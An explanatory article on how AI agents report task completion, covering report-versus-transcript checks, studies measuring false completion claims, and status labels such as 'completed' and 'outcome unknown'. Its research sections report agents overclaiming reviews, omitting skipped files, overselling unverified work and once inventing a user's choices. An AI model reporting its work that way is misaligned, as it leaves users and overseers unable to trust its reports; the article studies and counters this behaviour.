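# How AI agents report confidence and completion: scores, status labels and flagged assumptions

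## What an agent's report is and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write and test code, search documents and handle customer requests such as cancellations and refunds. When an agent finishes, it normally writes a short message about what it did. That message is the agent's report, and the person, program or other agent that acts on it is the recipient.

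Most reports are free prose, in which an agent can easily fail to distinguish what it did, what it observed and what it expects to be true. One remedy is to give the agent's confidence a fixed place in the report, where a person can find it and a program can read it. What to put there depends on how the agent produces its report and what other evidence of its work exists.

### How an agent produces its report

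A tool is outside software that the model can use by writing a request, or tool call, in a set format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to such software, gives an example. The call contains the name of a weather tool and one argument, the location New York. The reply contains a line of text with the temperature and conditions, and a flag showing that no error occurred.

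An agent's work is a loop of such calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes one version, in which the model reads the task and responds with text, tool calls or both. The surrounding software runs the tool calls and passes the results back to the model, which responds again. This repeats until the model writes a response with no tool calls, and that response is the report. In Anthropic's example, the task is to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then writes that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass.

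The model writes its final report by the same process as its earlier messages, and no step in this loop computes the report from the record of the work. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, so the agent may be relying on that summary when it reports on its early steps.

A reader can check an agent's report against the transcript, which holds the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The surrounding software saves the calls and results as they happen, so that part of the transcript does not depend on the agent's wording. The messages the agent writes as it works deserve no more trust than its report.

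### Why recipients rely on it

A recipient with access to the transcript could read it instead of the report, but few read it in full. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers now often hand over a task and come back to a report, and that an agent resuming the work in a new session depends on whatever record the earlier session left.

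An agent's final report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of their tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average against the logs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

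Some of this is unavoidable, since few readers want a separate line for each of 59 actions. But about a third of the claims asserted an outcome ("all tests pass") rather than an action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that outcomes are the claims a reader most needs to check and the hardest to confirm from a list of actions. All of their sessions involved coding. An agent that handles orders may take far fewer steps, which would shorten its transcript but not make its outcomes easier to confirm.

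Reading transcripts is also slow. In a user study in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about how an agent had spent its time during a run, what files it had produced and where it had needed to debug. With the agent's ordinary viewer, they took 145 seconds per question and got 80% right. With an interface built for the purpose, they took 90 seconds and got 93% right. Eight people are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but spending a minute or two on each question helps explain why people turn to the report first. Even when people do check an agent's work, they can miss errors that matter. Participants in a study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential ones.

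When an agent reports to another agent, the recipient may have no transcript to check the report against. A main agent can start subagents, which are separate agents that handle parts of a task. Anthropic's documentation explains that only a subagent's final message returns to the main agent, without the subagent's tool calls and their results. This is meant to keep the main agent's conversation short, but it also leaves the main agent with no record that could reveal an error in the message. The main agent may then condense the message again for its own report, leaving the person who reads it another step removed from the subagent's work.

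### Report, transcript and resulting state

An agent's report can be checked against the transcript, which shows what the agent did and what came back, and against the resulting state, which is what is true in the outside system after the action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund task checks the system for a refund with the status "processed" and separately checks the transcript for the required tool calls, including an identity check and the refund itself.

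Checking a report against the transcript can be quite mechanical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then checked the tool results to see whether at least one distinctive line from each file had reached the model. If an agent claims to have read every file in full but one file never reached the model, the claim is false. The check doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or the quality of its review.

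A transcript can't always confirm a report, because every step in it can be genuine while the result is missing. Yang and colleagues, who found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a sample of 435 reports, describe a user who wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user found the problem by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts.

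An agent can also do the work correctly but report it wrongly. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in simulated physical surroundings, takes finished runs and replaces only the final report, leaving the agent's actions and the final state of the simulated world unchanged. A run counts as a success only if the world is in the required state and the report matches it. If every report is correct, the success rate equals the share of runs in which the agent achieved the required state. If reports are chosen at random between two options, the rate falls to about half that share. The halving follows from arithmetic, but it shows how much of an agent's useful work a recipient could lose through bad reporting alone.

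### An order, a refund and an email

An invented customer-service agent has three tasks: cancel an order, refund $120 and email the customer. It calls the cancellation tool, which returns success, then looks up the order in a second call, which shows it as cancelled. It calls the refund tool, but the call times out, meaning that no reply arrives within the time allowed. It sends the email to an address from an old record, and the mail server accepts the message. It then reports, "Done, the order is cancelled, refunded and the customer notified."

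The sentence gives all three results the same standing, although the evidence behind them differs a good deal.

The cancellation has the best support because the agent checked the order after acting, and that check could have shown that the order was still open. The report matches both the transcript and the resulting state.

The transcript contains the refund request but no response. The payments company Gr4vy warns merchants that a timeout does not necessarily mean a payment or refund has failed, only that the connection dropped before a definite response came back. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* likewise says that when a connection fails, the caller may not know whether Stripe received the request or carried it out. The transcript looks the same whether or not the refund went through, so somebody has to check the refund in the payment system.

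The recipient needs to know about the timeout to decide what to do next. If the refund never went through and nobody checks, the customer is short $120. If somebody learns of the timeout and issues the refund again, the customer may receive $240. Stripe guards against such duplicates with an identifier that the caller attaches to each request. Repeating the request with the same identifier within 24 hours does not carry out the operation twice, but a new identifier can start a second one. A recipient who has read only the word "refunded" won't know to check any of this. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for studying risky behaviour, has a category for agents that report an action as successful after a tool has returned a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome. By that standard, the agent's claim is faulty even if the refund went through.

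The email claim seems better supported because the mail server replied, but that reply doesn't show that the customer was notified. Under RFC 1123's *Reliable Mail Receipt*, part of the technical rules for internet mail, a server that accepts a message takes responsibility for delivering it or passing it along. Delivery can still fail afterwards, in which case the server must send a failure notice. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) gives an example in which the sender cannot reach the destination's server and hands the message to an intermediate one, which replies "OK" before trying to contact the destination. A failure notice may therefore arrive after the agent has finished and reported.

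Because the record is old, the address may still work but belong to someone else, or the customer may have stopped reading it. In either case every server will accept the message, and no failure notice will reveal the problem. The agent assumed that the address was current, but its report doesn't mention the assumption. Choices like this are hard to avoid. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants could not always specify a task completely in advance, so the agent chose one of many possible courses. The study concludes that a review interface should make the unspecified points easier to see, since asking the user about every small choice would be a burden.

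### The same report as a structured record

A structured field is a named slot with a fixed set or type of values, which a program can read. Tools already return them. Under the Model Context Protocol, the maker of a weather tool can declare in advance that each reply will contain a number for temperature, text for conditions and a number for humidity. A program can then compare the temperature with a threshold without interpreting a sentence. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance for companies that build agents, recommends declaring every agent's output in the same way and agreeing on formats for passing work between agents. It warns that when each team improvises a format, agents interpret their objectives inconsistently and handoffs break.

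However, a field's usefulness depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's agent loop attaches a field to the end of each run, with the value "success" if the agent finished normally and other values if it stopped for reasons such as reaching a limit on turns or spending. The customer-service run would be marked "success" because the agent stopped on its own and wrote a final message. A recipient could not tell from that value what happened with the refund.

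Fields that describe the three actions separately would look more like this:

| Action | Status | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the order | Completed | 0.99 | None |
| Refund $120 | Outcome unknown | 0.50 | None |
| Email the customer | Attempted and believed successful | 0.70 | The address in the old record is still the customer's |

The scores are invented for the example. The record is a little longer than the original sentence, and it points the recipient to the payment system and the customer's contact details. A report with fields can still be false, because the agent could enter "completed" beside the refund as easily as it wrote "refunded" in prose.

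The last three columns each show a design that a report can use alone or with the others. A status label shows how far an action got and how good the evidence for that is. A confidence score is the agent's probability, from 0 to 1, that a stated event has happened or will happen, in this case that the order is cancelled, the refund went through and the customer receives the email. A flag on an unconfirmed assumption marks something the agent relied on as true without checking it or being told it.

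## False completion claims: what counts as one and how common they are

The agent in the invented order had no grounds for saying it had refunded the customer, but the claim is false only if the refund never went through. Researchers differ in how they treat such unsupported claims, which is one reason their published rates range from under 2% to over 80%.

### Five kinds of report

| Kind | Definition | Example from the order |
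|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | The agent reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do | It says it checked the refund in the payment system, but it made no such call |
| False success | The agent claims completion and the resulting state contradicts the claim | It says "refunded", and the payment system has no refund |
| Omission of a known gap | The agent leaves out missing work or an error that its transcript shows | It describes the cancellation and the email and doesn't mention the refund |
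| Unsupported claim | The agent asserts more than its evidence establishes | It says "refunded" after a timeout, whatever happened to the money |
| Honest failure | The work failed or remained incomplete, and the agent says so | It says that the payment system rejected the refund |

A reader can find an overclaim by comparing the report with the transcript, but to find a false success they must check the state the agent left behind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) likewise defines false success by the end state of the agent's environment. An agent can make either error without the other. When the coding agent pushed to the wrong branch and reported "Done", that was a false success but not an overclaim. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if the file contains nothing important.

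A claim can also belong to two kinds. If an agent reports "Refunded" after a timeout, the claim is unsupported whether or not the refund went through, and it is also a false success if the payment system shows no refund.

None of these definitions depends on what the agent intended. A gap is "known" if the transcript shows it, whether or not the agent took it into account when writing the report.

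### Hard cases

An agent can misreport work that it did correctly. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending to-dos had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory held only 10. The four files existed, so a test of the outcome would have passed despite the wrong count. Another agent said it had added a new tooltip in seven places in an interface, but it overclaimed one of them, where it had added only the supporting code. Yang and colleagues argue that a correction should keep the six completed updates and flag the seventh, since withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

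A "done" that is true only by luck is harder to classify. If the refund went through despite the timeout, the agent's claim is not a false success, but it is still unsupported, because the agent would have made the same claim on the same evidence if the refund had failed. Requiring a separate check for every claim would be too strict, though. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a standard installation command and reported that the command had created a certain file. The agent never looked for the file, but the researchers accepted the claim because the installation succeeded and normally creates that file. A timeout gives no comparable reason to expect that a refund went through.

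Some claims are hard to classify. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which the AI research organisation Transluce studied real sessions, describes an agent that added a link to a website's sidebar and deployed the change. The page was behind a sign-in screen, so the agent could not see it, yet the agent listed the link under "Verified working". The link was probably there, but nobody had verified it. Transluce counts this as a misleading claim but marks the case as borderline.

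An agent can mislead readers without saying anything false if it doesn't mention the files it skipped. In a test by Smyth and colleagues, the model GPT-5.6-terra reviewed a payments service of 221 program files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all of them. That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. A reader would probably assume it had read everything. By contrast, when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 240 mathematical proofs, it reported reading 74 line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

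Whether silence about skipped work counts as an omission depends on the request. An agent asked for a full review needs to mention any files it did not read, but one asked for a quick look at a few files does not. Under Transluce's rules, a caveat counts only if it names the specific gap, so inviting the user to report any problems does not disclose that the agent never ran the test suite.

### Reviews that skipped files

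Smyth and colleagues built the OverclaimBench tests to measure how often agents present an incomplete review as a complete one. In its five tasks, agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), check mathematical proofs (240 files) and plan a software team's next period of work from its backlog (519 files). Each set of files contains one to four planted defects, such as stored payment-card numbers or a backup job that reports success while failing.

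The tasks were long but feasible. For the eight proprietary models, even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among them. The researchers ran each of these models in its maker's own command-line tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, and ran four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three coding tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

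The prompts included an explicit request for agents to report how they had scoped their review, and nothing that pressured them to hide gaps in coverage.

The test for "touching" a file was generous. A file counted if one distinctive line from it appeared in any tool result, including a subagent's. A search result could therefore be enough, but the file's name alone was not. For each run that missed a file, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It then classified the run as an admission of the gap, an omission, or an overclaim, which required an explicit false claim of full reading. The model judged each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs.

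Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the missed files (27.5%). Misleading reports made up about 55% of all runs.

| Model | Touched every file, % of runs | Admitted the gap, % of incomplete runs | Omitted it, % of incomplete runs | Overclaimed, % of incomplete runs |
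|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 33 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 15 | 22 | 63 |
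| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 18 | 9 | 74 |

The choice of definition changes which models look reliable. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate by far, but it failed to mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gap or made an explicit false claim, which it did in 59% of its incomplete runs. When both errors are counted, Opus 5 misled least often and GPT-5.6-luna most often, at 96%.

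Some of the false claims greatly overstated how much the agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims were not mainly due to overlooking a file or two.

The generous test also accepted some doubtful claims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs in a run that counted as complete, although it had received only 57% of the lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one defective proof on its own. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A record of which lines the model received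 can't show whether it checked them as carefully as it claimed.

#### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Unread evidence explains much of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. Admitting a gap doesn't make a review better, but it lets the recipient know that more checking is needed, whereas a false claim of full coverage gives no such warning.

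#### The effect of delegation

Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting the files among subagents would help. In 1,200 further runs with three Claude and three GPT models, they required subagents in half and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

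But agents disclosed the remaining gaps less often, and 93.8% of incomplete reviews were misleading with delegation, against 80.7% without it. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already misleading in nearly every incomplete run. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because delegation left fewer gaps to report. Within each company's range, more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

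The rates come from demanding reviews in which the researchers spread evidence across many connected files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. With only five tasks, 80.4% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent's next report will be misleading.

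### False claims in ordinary coding work

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 everyday coding sessions, using logs that developers chose to share. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the status of its work. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts of the task were complete, but the developer reported in the next message an error caused by a missing database column.

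Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of the passages labelled as misreporting in that study and kept those in which the agent admitted or corrected the error when challenged. They could determine what was wrong with 339 claims, which they sorted into eleven subtypes within four categories. Some claims belong to more than one.

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. In 110 of them, the agent said that something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour that the code did not deliver under at least one condition. For example, one agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for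 its host program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Misreported observations, which cover wrong quantities, actions and check results, make up 13.3%. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error.

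In another 8.3%, the agent credited real evidence to the wrong source, object or version. One agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health result was for the previous version. The remaining category, faulty technical explanations (12.4%), covers cases where the agent stated a guess about a cause as fact or gave a wrong rule about how a tool behaves.

In many of these errors, the agent had actually edited the file, run the test or pushed the change, but then claimed a broader result than that step could establish. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent state which condition it tested and what remains unchecked. In the plugin case, the agent would have reported that the isolated test passed and that it had not yet tested startup in the real program.

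Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns, with a median of three. The agents' recorded response and execution time averaged 12.7 minutes, excluding the time people spent reading or thinking. In these cases, 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, against 18% in a comparison sample. Some of that dissatisfaction may be with broken software rather than with the agent's report. The cases exclude false claims that nobody noticed.

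To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each, whether or not a user had complained. They identified at least one error in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

Transluce instead counted sessions that contained "overselling", which it defines as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Using a language model, it found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In 3,627 sessions from its own staff's use of coding agents, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%.

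### Detecting false claims from the transcript

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra, guided by their categories, to check each claim in a report against the transcript up to that point. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports and compared it with the same model given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the plain request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79%. Macro-F1 combines these two measures into one score, does the same for faithful claims, and averages the two scores. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, and the plain request's was 80.42%.

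A recipient relying on FaithDetector would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. For example, it flagged the claim about the installation command because the agent had not looked for the new file. The test measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector also checks only the transcript. If a payment tool returned success for a refund that later failed, the transcript would support the agent's claim and the detector would have no basis for flagging it.

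### Why the rates differ

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% of 774 | Twelve models, including Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% of 435 | Mostly Claude models |
| Transluce | Public sessions with any overselling | 34.7% of 4,788 | Mostly Claude Opus 4.6 |
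| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer objection that involved misreporting | 22.58% of 16,118 | Several coding tools, September 2024 to April 2026 |
| Transluce | Public sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | Mostly Claude Opus 4.6 |

The measured rate of false claims depends heavily on whether a study counts claims, reports or sessions. A report with many claims has more chances to contain a false one, and a long session has even more. FaithDetector's test results imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful, compared with the 37% of reports that contained at least one. The 22.58% from Tang and colleagues is a share of problems, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of sessions even if each came from a different one.

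Transluce's two figures differ because the 1.8% counts only severe cases. To count as severe, a misleading claim had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. The sidebar link did not qualify. In one severe case, a planning tool returned sixteen empty answers in place of the user's choices. The agent invented the choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow and told the user it had recorded their decisions. The refund claim in the invented order might also qualify, because under Transluce's rules, reading an error and then reporting success is a sign of flagrant conduct. The 1.8% is therefore a poor measure of how often a recipient will read something untrue, although it may be the better measure of how often the agent's conduct is alarming.

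The way researchers find cases can raise or lower the rate they report. Smyth and colleagues chose tasks in which agents tended to leave work undone, then calculated what share of the incomplete runs were misleading. Tang and colleagues could count a false claim only if a developer objected in the conversation. Developers object often, and users pushed back in 44% of turns in *SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding sessions. But developers don't object to false claims they believe, so the count misses those claims.

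How often agents oversell their work also seems to depend on who uses them and for what. Transluce applied the same rules to both sets of sessions and found overselling about six times as often in the public set as in its own. Its data can't separate the effects of users, tasks and models, so its results for individual models can't be used to rank them. Those results range from 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (37 sessions) down to 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 (46 sessions).

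The studies of real sessions also share data. *SWE-chat* supplied all the sessions in Yang and colleagues' study, the public sessions in Transluce's analysis and 5,785 of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. All three found that misreporting is common, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. *SWE-chat* covers public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the agent responses that Tang and colleagues examined from it.

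The available data don't show whether newer agents make false completion claims more or less often. Tang and colleagues found that problems per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting grew as a share of those problems. The growth was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions. Some of it may have occurred because command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common, became a larger part of the data. OverclaimBench tests more recent models than those in the public sessions, but its file reviews differ too much from ordinary coding work to show a trend.

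## Status labels: completed, attempted and believed successful, outcome unknown, failed

An agent can easily claim more than its evidence supports, because the word "done" covers both effects it has seen and effects it only expects. A status label separates the two by giving each value a condition that must be met before the agent, or whoever else sets the label, can use it.

### What each label asserts

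| Label | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent took the action and then observed its intended effect in the resulting state | The agent cancels the order, looks it up and finds it cancelled |
| Attempted and believed successful | The agent took the action and the evidence favours success, but the agent did not observe the resulting state | The mail server accepts the email |
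| Outcome unknown | The action may or may not have taken effect, and the evidence does not favour either | The refund call times out |
| Failed | The agent tried to take the action, and a definite refusal or a later observation shows that it had no effect | The payment system rejects the refund |
| Not attempted | The agent made no call that could have produced the effect | The agent stops because $120 is above its refund limit |
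| Partly done | Some named parts of the action took effect and others did not | The agent refunds $80 to a card but cannot return the $40 paid by voucher |

The first three examples come from the invented run, and the other three are variations on it.

Every label combines a claim about the action with a claim about the evidence. "Completed" is false if the agent never checked that the order was cancelled, even if it was. "Attempted and believed successful" remains true if an email bounces an hour after the report, as long as the evidence favoured delivery when the agent reported. "Believed" refers to what the evidence supports, so a reader can check the label against the transcript without knowing how the model works internally. The evidence can change after the report, so the label also needs a timestamp.

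"Completed" differs from "attempted and believed successful" in requiring confirmation, which is an observation of the resulting state, made after the action, that would reveal a failure. The agent's lookup of the order qualifies. The cancellation tool's "success" reply also qualifies if the tool sends it only after changing the order and would have replied differently had the change failed. If the tool replies as soon as it queues the request, the reply shows only that the request was received. An agent that can't tell which kind of reply it has should treat it as unconfirmed.

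These conditions are stricter than the ones researchers use to judge whether a report is faithful. Yang and colleagues accepted an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because successful installations normally do. Under these labels, the agent would report the file's creation as "attempted and believed successful". The same label would have suited the agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch. That agent would still have been wrong about the pull request, but the user would have known that it hadn't looked at the pull request.

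"Not attempted" and "failed" both leave the recipient without the result, but only a failed attempt can leave changes to clean up, such as an order locked for editing. An agent that reports "not attempted" should also say why, because a refund above its limit needs a manager, while a refund it forgot needs only another run.

"Partly done" is useless unless the reader can tell which part is done. Someone who reads only that a $120 refund is partly done may send the full amount again. The label works best as a heading, with a separate label under it for each part, such as "$80 to the card: completed" and "$40 to the voucher: failed."

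### Borderline cases

The right label often depends on how the report describes the intended effect. For the email, the effect could be that the mail server accepts the message, that it reaches the mailbox, or that the customer learns about the refund. The agent has confirmed the first, but has only some evidence for the second and very little for the third. An agent can nearly always justify "completed" by defining the effect narrowly enough, so the report should take its wording from the request. The request here was to email the customer, and a server accepting the message is not enough to meet it.

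The label for a refund that the payment system lists as "pending" also depends on what the task was. If the agent was asked only to issue the refund, it can report "completed", because it has observed that effect. If it was asked to return the money, the label should be "attempted and believed successful" until the payment settles.

Sometimes a task is already done when the agent attempts it. Suppose a human colleague cancelled an order an hour before the agent tried to, so the tool returns an error. If the agent reported "failed", the recipient would try to fix an order that needs no fixing. Anyone reconstructing events from a "completed" label would wrongly think the agent had cancelled the order. "Not attempted" is also false because the agent did make the call. No label in the table fits well, so the agent can at best add that the order was already cancelled.

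A similar but more dangerous case arises if the agent checks the payment system after the timeout and finds a $120 refund to the same customer. That refund may be for another item the customer returned the day before. A lookup confirms the agent's action only if the agent can match the record to the action, for example by a reference number.

An agent may check only a sample of a large batch. If it updates 500 customer records, then opens 20 and finds them correct, those 20 updates are completed. The other 480 are attempted and believed successful, even though the sample is evidence that they worked. Labelling the whole batch "completed" would hide the fact that most of the updates were not checked.

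The labels also don't include "attempted and believed unsuccessful", though a designer could add it. It would fit a refund attempt that ends with an unexplained "internal error" from the payment system. The error makes failure more likely than success, but it doesn't rule out that the refund went through before the error occurred. Without the extra label, "outcome unknown" is the safer choice even though it stretches the definition, because a recipient who reads "failed" may try the refund again.

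### Why an unknown outcome is not a failure

Retrying a refund is reasonable if it failed but risky if its outcome is unknown. Suppose, as in the invented record, that there is a 0.5 chance that the first request for a $120 refund went through. Retrying without checking would then overpay the customer by $60 on average, and doing nothing would underpay by the same average amount. The recipient of the status label does better to check the payment system first if checking costs less than $60.

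Some actions are safe to repeat. If an agent cancels an order twice, the result is the same as cancelling it once. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Operations that set a value, such as changing a delivery address, are usually idempotent, unlike most operations that add to a value, such as making a payment.

An idempotency key gives a payment the same property. It is the identifier that Stripe uses to guard against duplicate requests, and it works as follows:

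1. Before the first request, the caller creates an identifier that it will use for this refund and no other.
2. The caller sends the identifier with the request, and the payment service stores it together with the result.
3. If no reply arrives, the caller sends the same request with the same identifier.
4. If the service already has a result under that identifier, it returns the stored result. If the first request never arrived, the service carries out the refund now.

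In both cases the customer gets only one refund. The retry also gets the caller the reply it was missing, so the outcome is no longer unknown.

The key protects against a duplicate refund only if it was on the first request, since nobody can add it afterwards. Whoever retries must use the same key, so an agent that hands over a refund with an unknown outcome should include the key beside the label. The key also expires, after 24 hours in Stripe's case, so a recipient who finds the report later than that should look up the refund instead of repeating the request. If the refund tool creates a new key on every call and never shows it to the agent, the payment service will treat a second call as a second refund.

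### The light at Three Mile Island

People in other fields learned earlier, and from more harmful failures, to separate a command from its effect. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, and part of the reactor's core melted.

Engineers had installed an indicator light for that valve in the control room after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. But the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, says the operators' not knowing that the valve was still open contributed to the accident.

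In the terms used here, the light indicated an attempt, but the operators read it as completion. It could not confirm that the valve had moved, because it would have looked the same if the valve had stuck. "Attempted and believed successful" would have been an accurate label, since valves normally respond to the signal, and it might have prompted someone to look for other evidence. An agent makes the same mistake when it receives the message "request accepted" and reports "refunded".

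After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants, under an item in *Task II.D*, to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. EPRI evaluated acoustic sensors as a more direct way to observe the effect. The sensors sit on the outside of the valve or on nearby pipes and pick up noise, which is much louder when steam is flowing than when the valve is tightly shut. Like the agent's lookup of the order, these sensors check the outcome and would give a different reading if the action had failed.

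### What email delivery notices distinguish

A mail server can send the author of an email a notice of what happened to it. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications*, set out the format, which engineers know as RFC 3464. For each recipient, the notice must contain one of five values:

- **Delivered:** the server delivered the message to the address the sender specified. Nobody has necessarily read it.
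- **Relayed:** the server passed the message into a system that takes no responsibility for reporting successful delivery.
- **Delayed:** the server has not yet managed to deliver the message or pass it on, and will keep trying.
- **Failed:** the server could not deliver the message and has given up.
- **Expanded:** the server delivered the message to the address and forwarded it to several others, so notices of failure or delay may still follow.

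"Relayed" is close to "attempted and believed successful". The server has passed the message on with no sign of a problem, but it may never receive confirmation that the message arrived. "Delivered" corresponds to "completed" if the goal is to get a message to a particular address. In the invented run, the agent had even less evidence than a "relayed" notice would provide. A "delivered" notice would be much stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't show whose address it was.

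None of the six labels corresponds to "delayed", because they all describe attempts that are over by the time the agent reports. An agent that starts slow processes needs a label for work still in progress, preferably with a date. The mail standard has a field for this date, which gives the time after which the server expects to stop trying.

The standard also records the outcome separately from its cause. Moore and Vaudreuil describe a server that can't reach its destination because requests for the destination's address keep timing out. The server may send a "delayed" notice after a few hours and a "failed" one after a few days. Both notices carry the same code for the cause, a temporary failure, so a program that read only the code could not tell whether the server was still trying. For the same reason, "timeout" is a good explanation to put beside an agent's label but a poor label, because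 it describes what went wrong with the call and omits what is known about the refund.

### "Completed" in Agent2Agent and Model Context Protocol

Two open protocols attach status labels to agents' work. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. The Tasks extension to the Model Context Protocol covers tool calls that are too slow for the caller to wait for.

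Status labels matter a lot in Agent2Agent. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so it can follow the task only through the messages, results and states that the other agent sends back. Version 1.0 of the protocol has nine states, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines in a sentence or two each. "Submitted" and "working" describe tasks under way, and "input required" and "authentication required" describe tasks waiting for something. A task ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". The ninth state is "unspecified".

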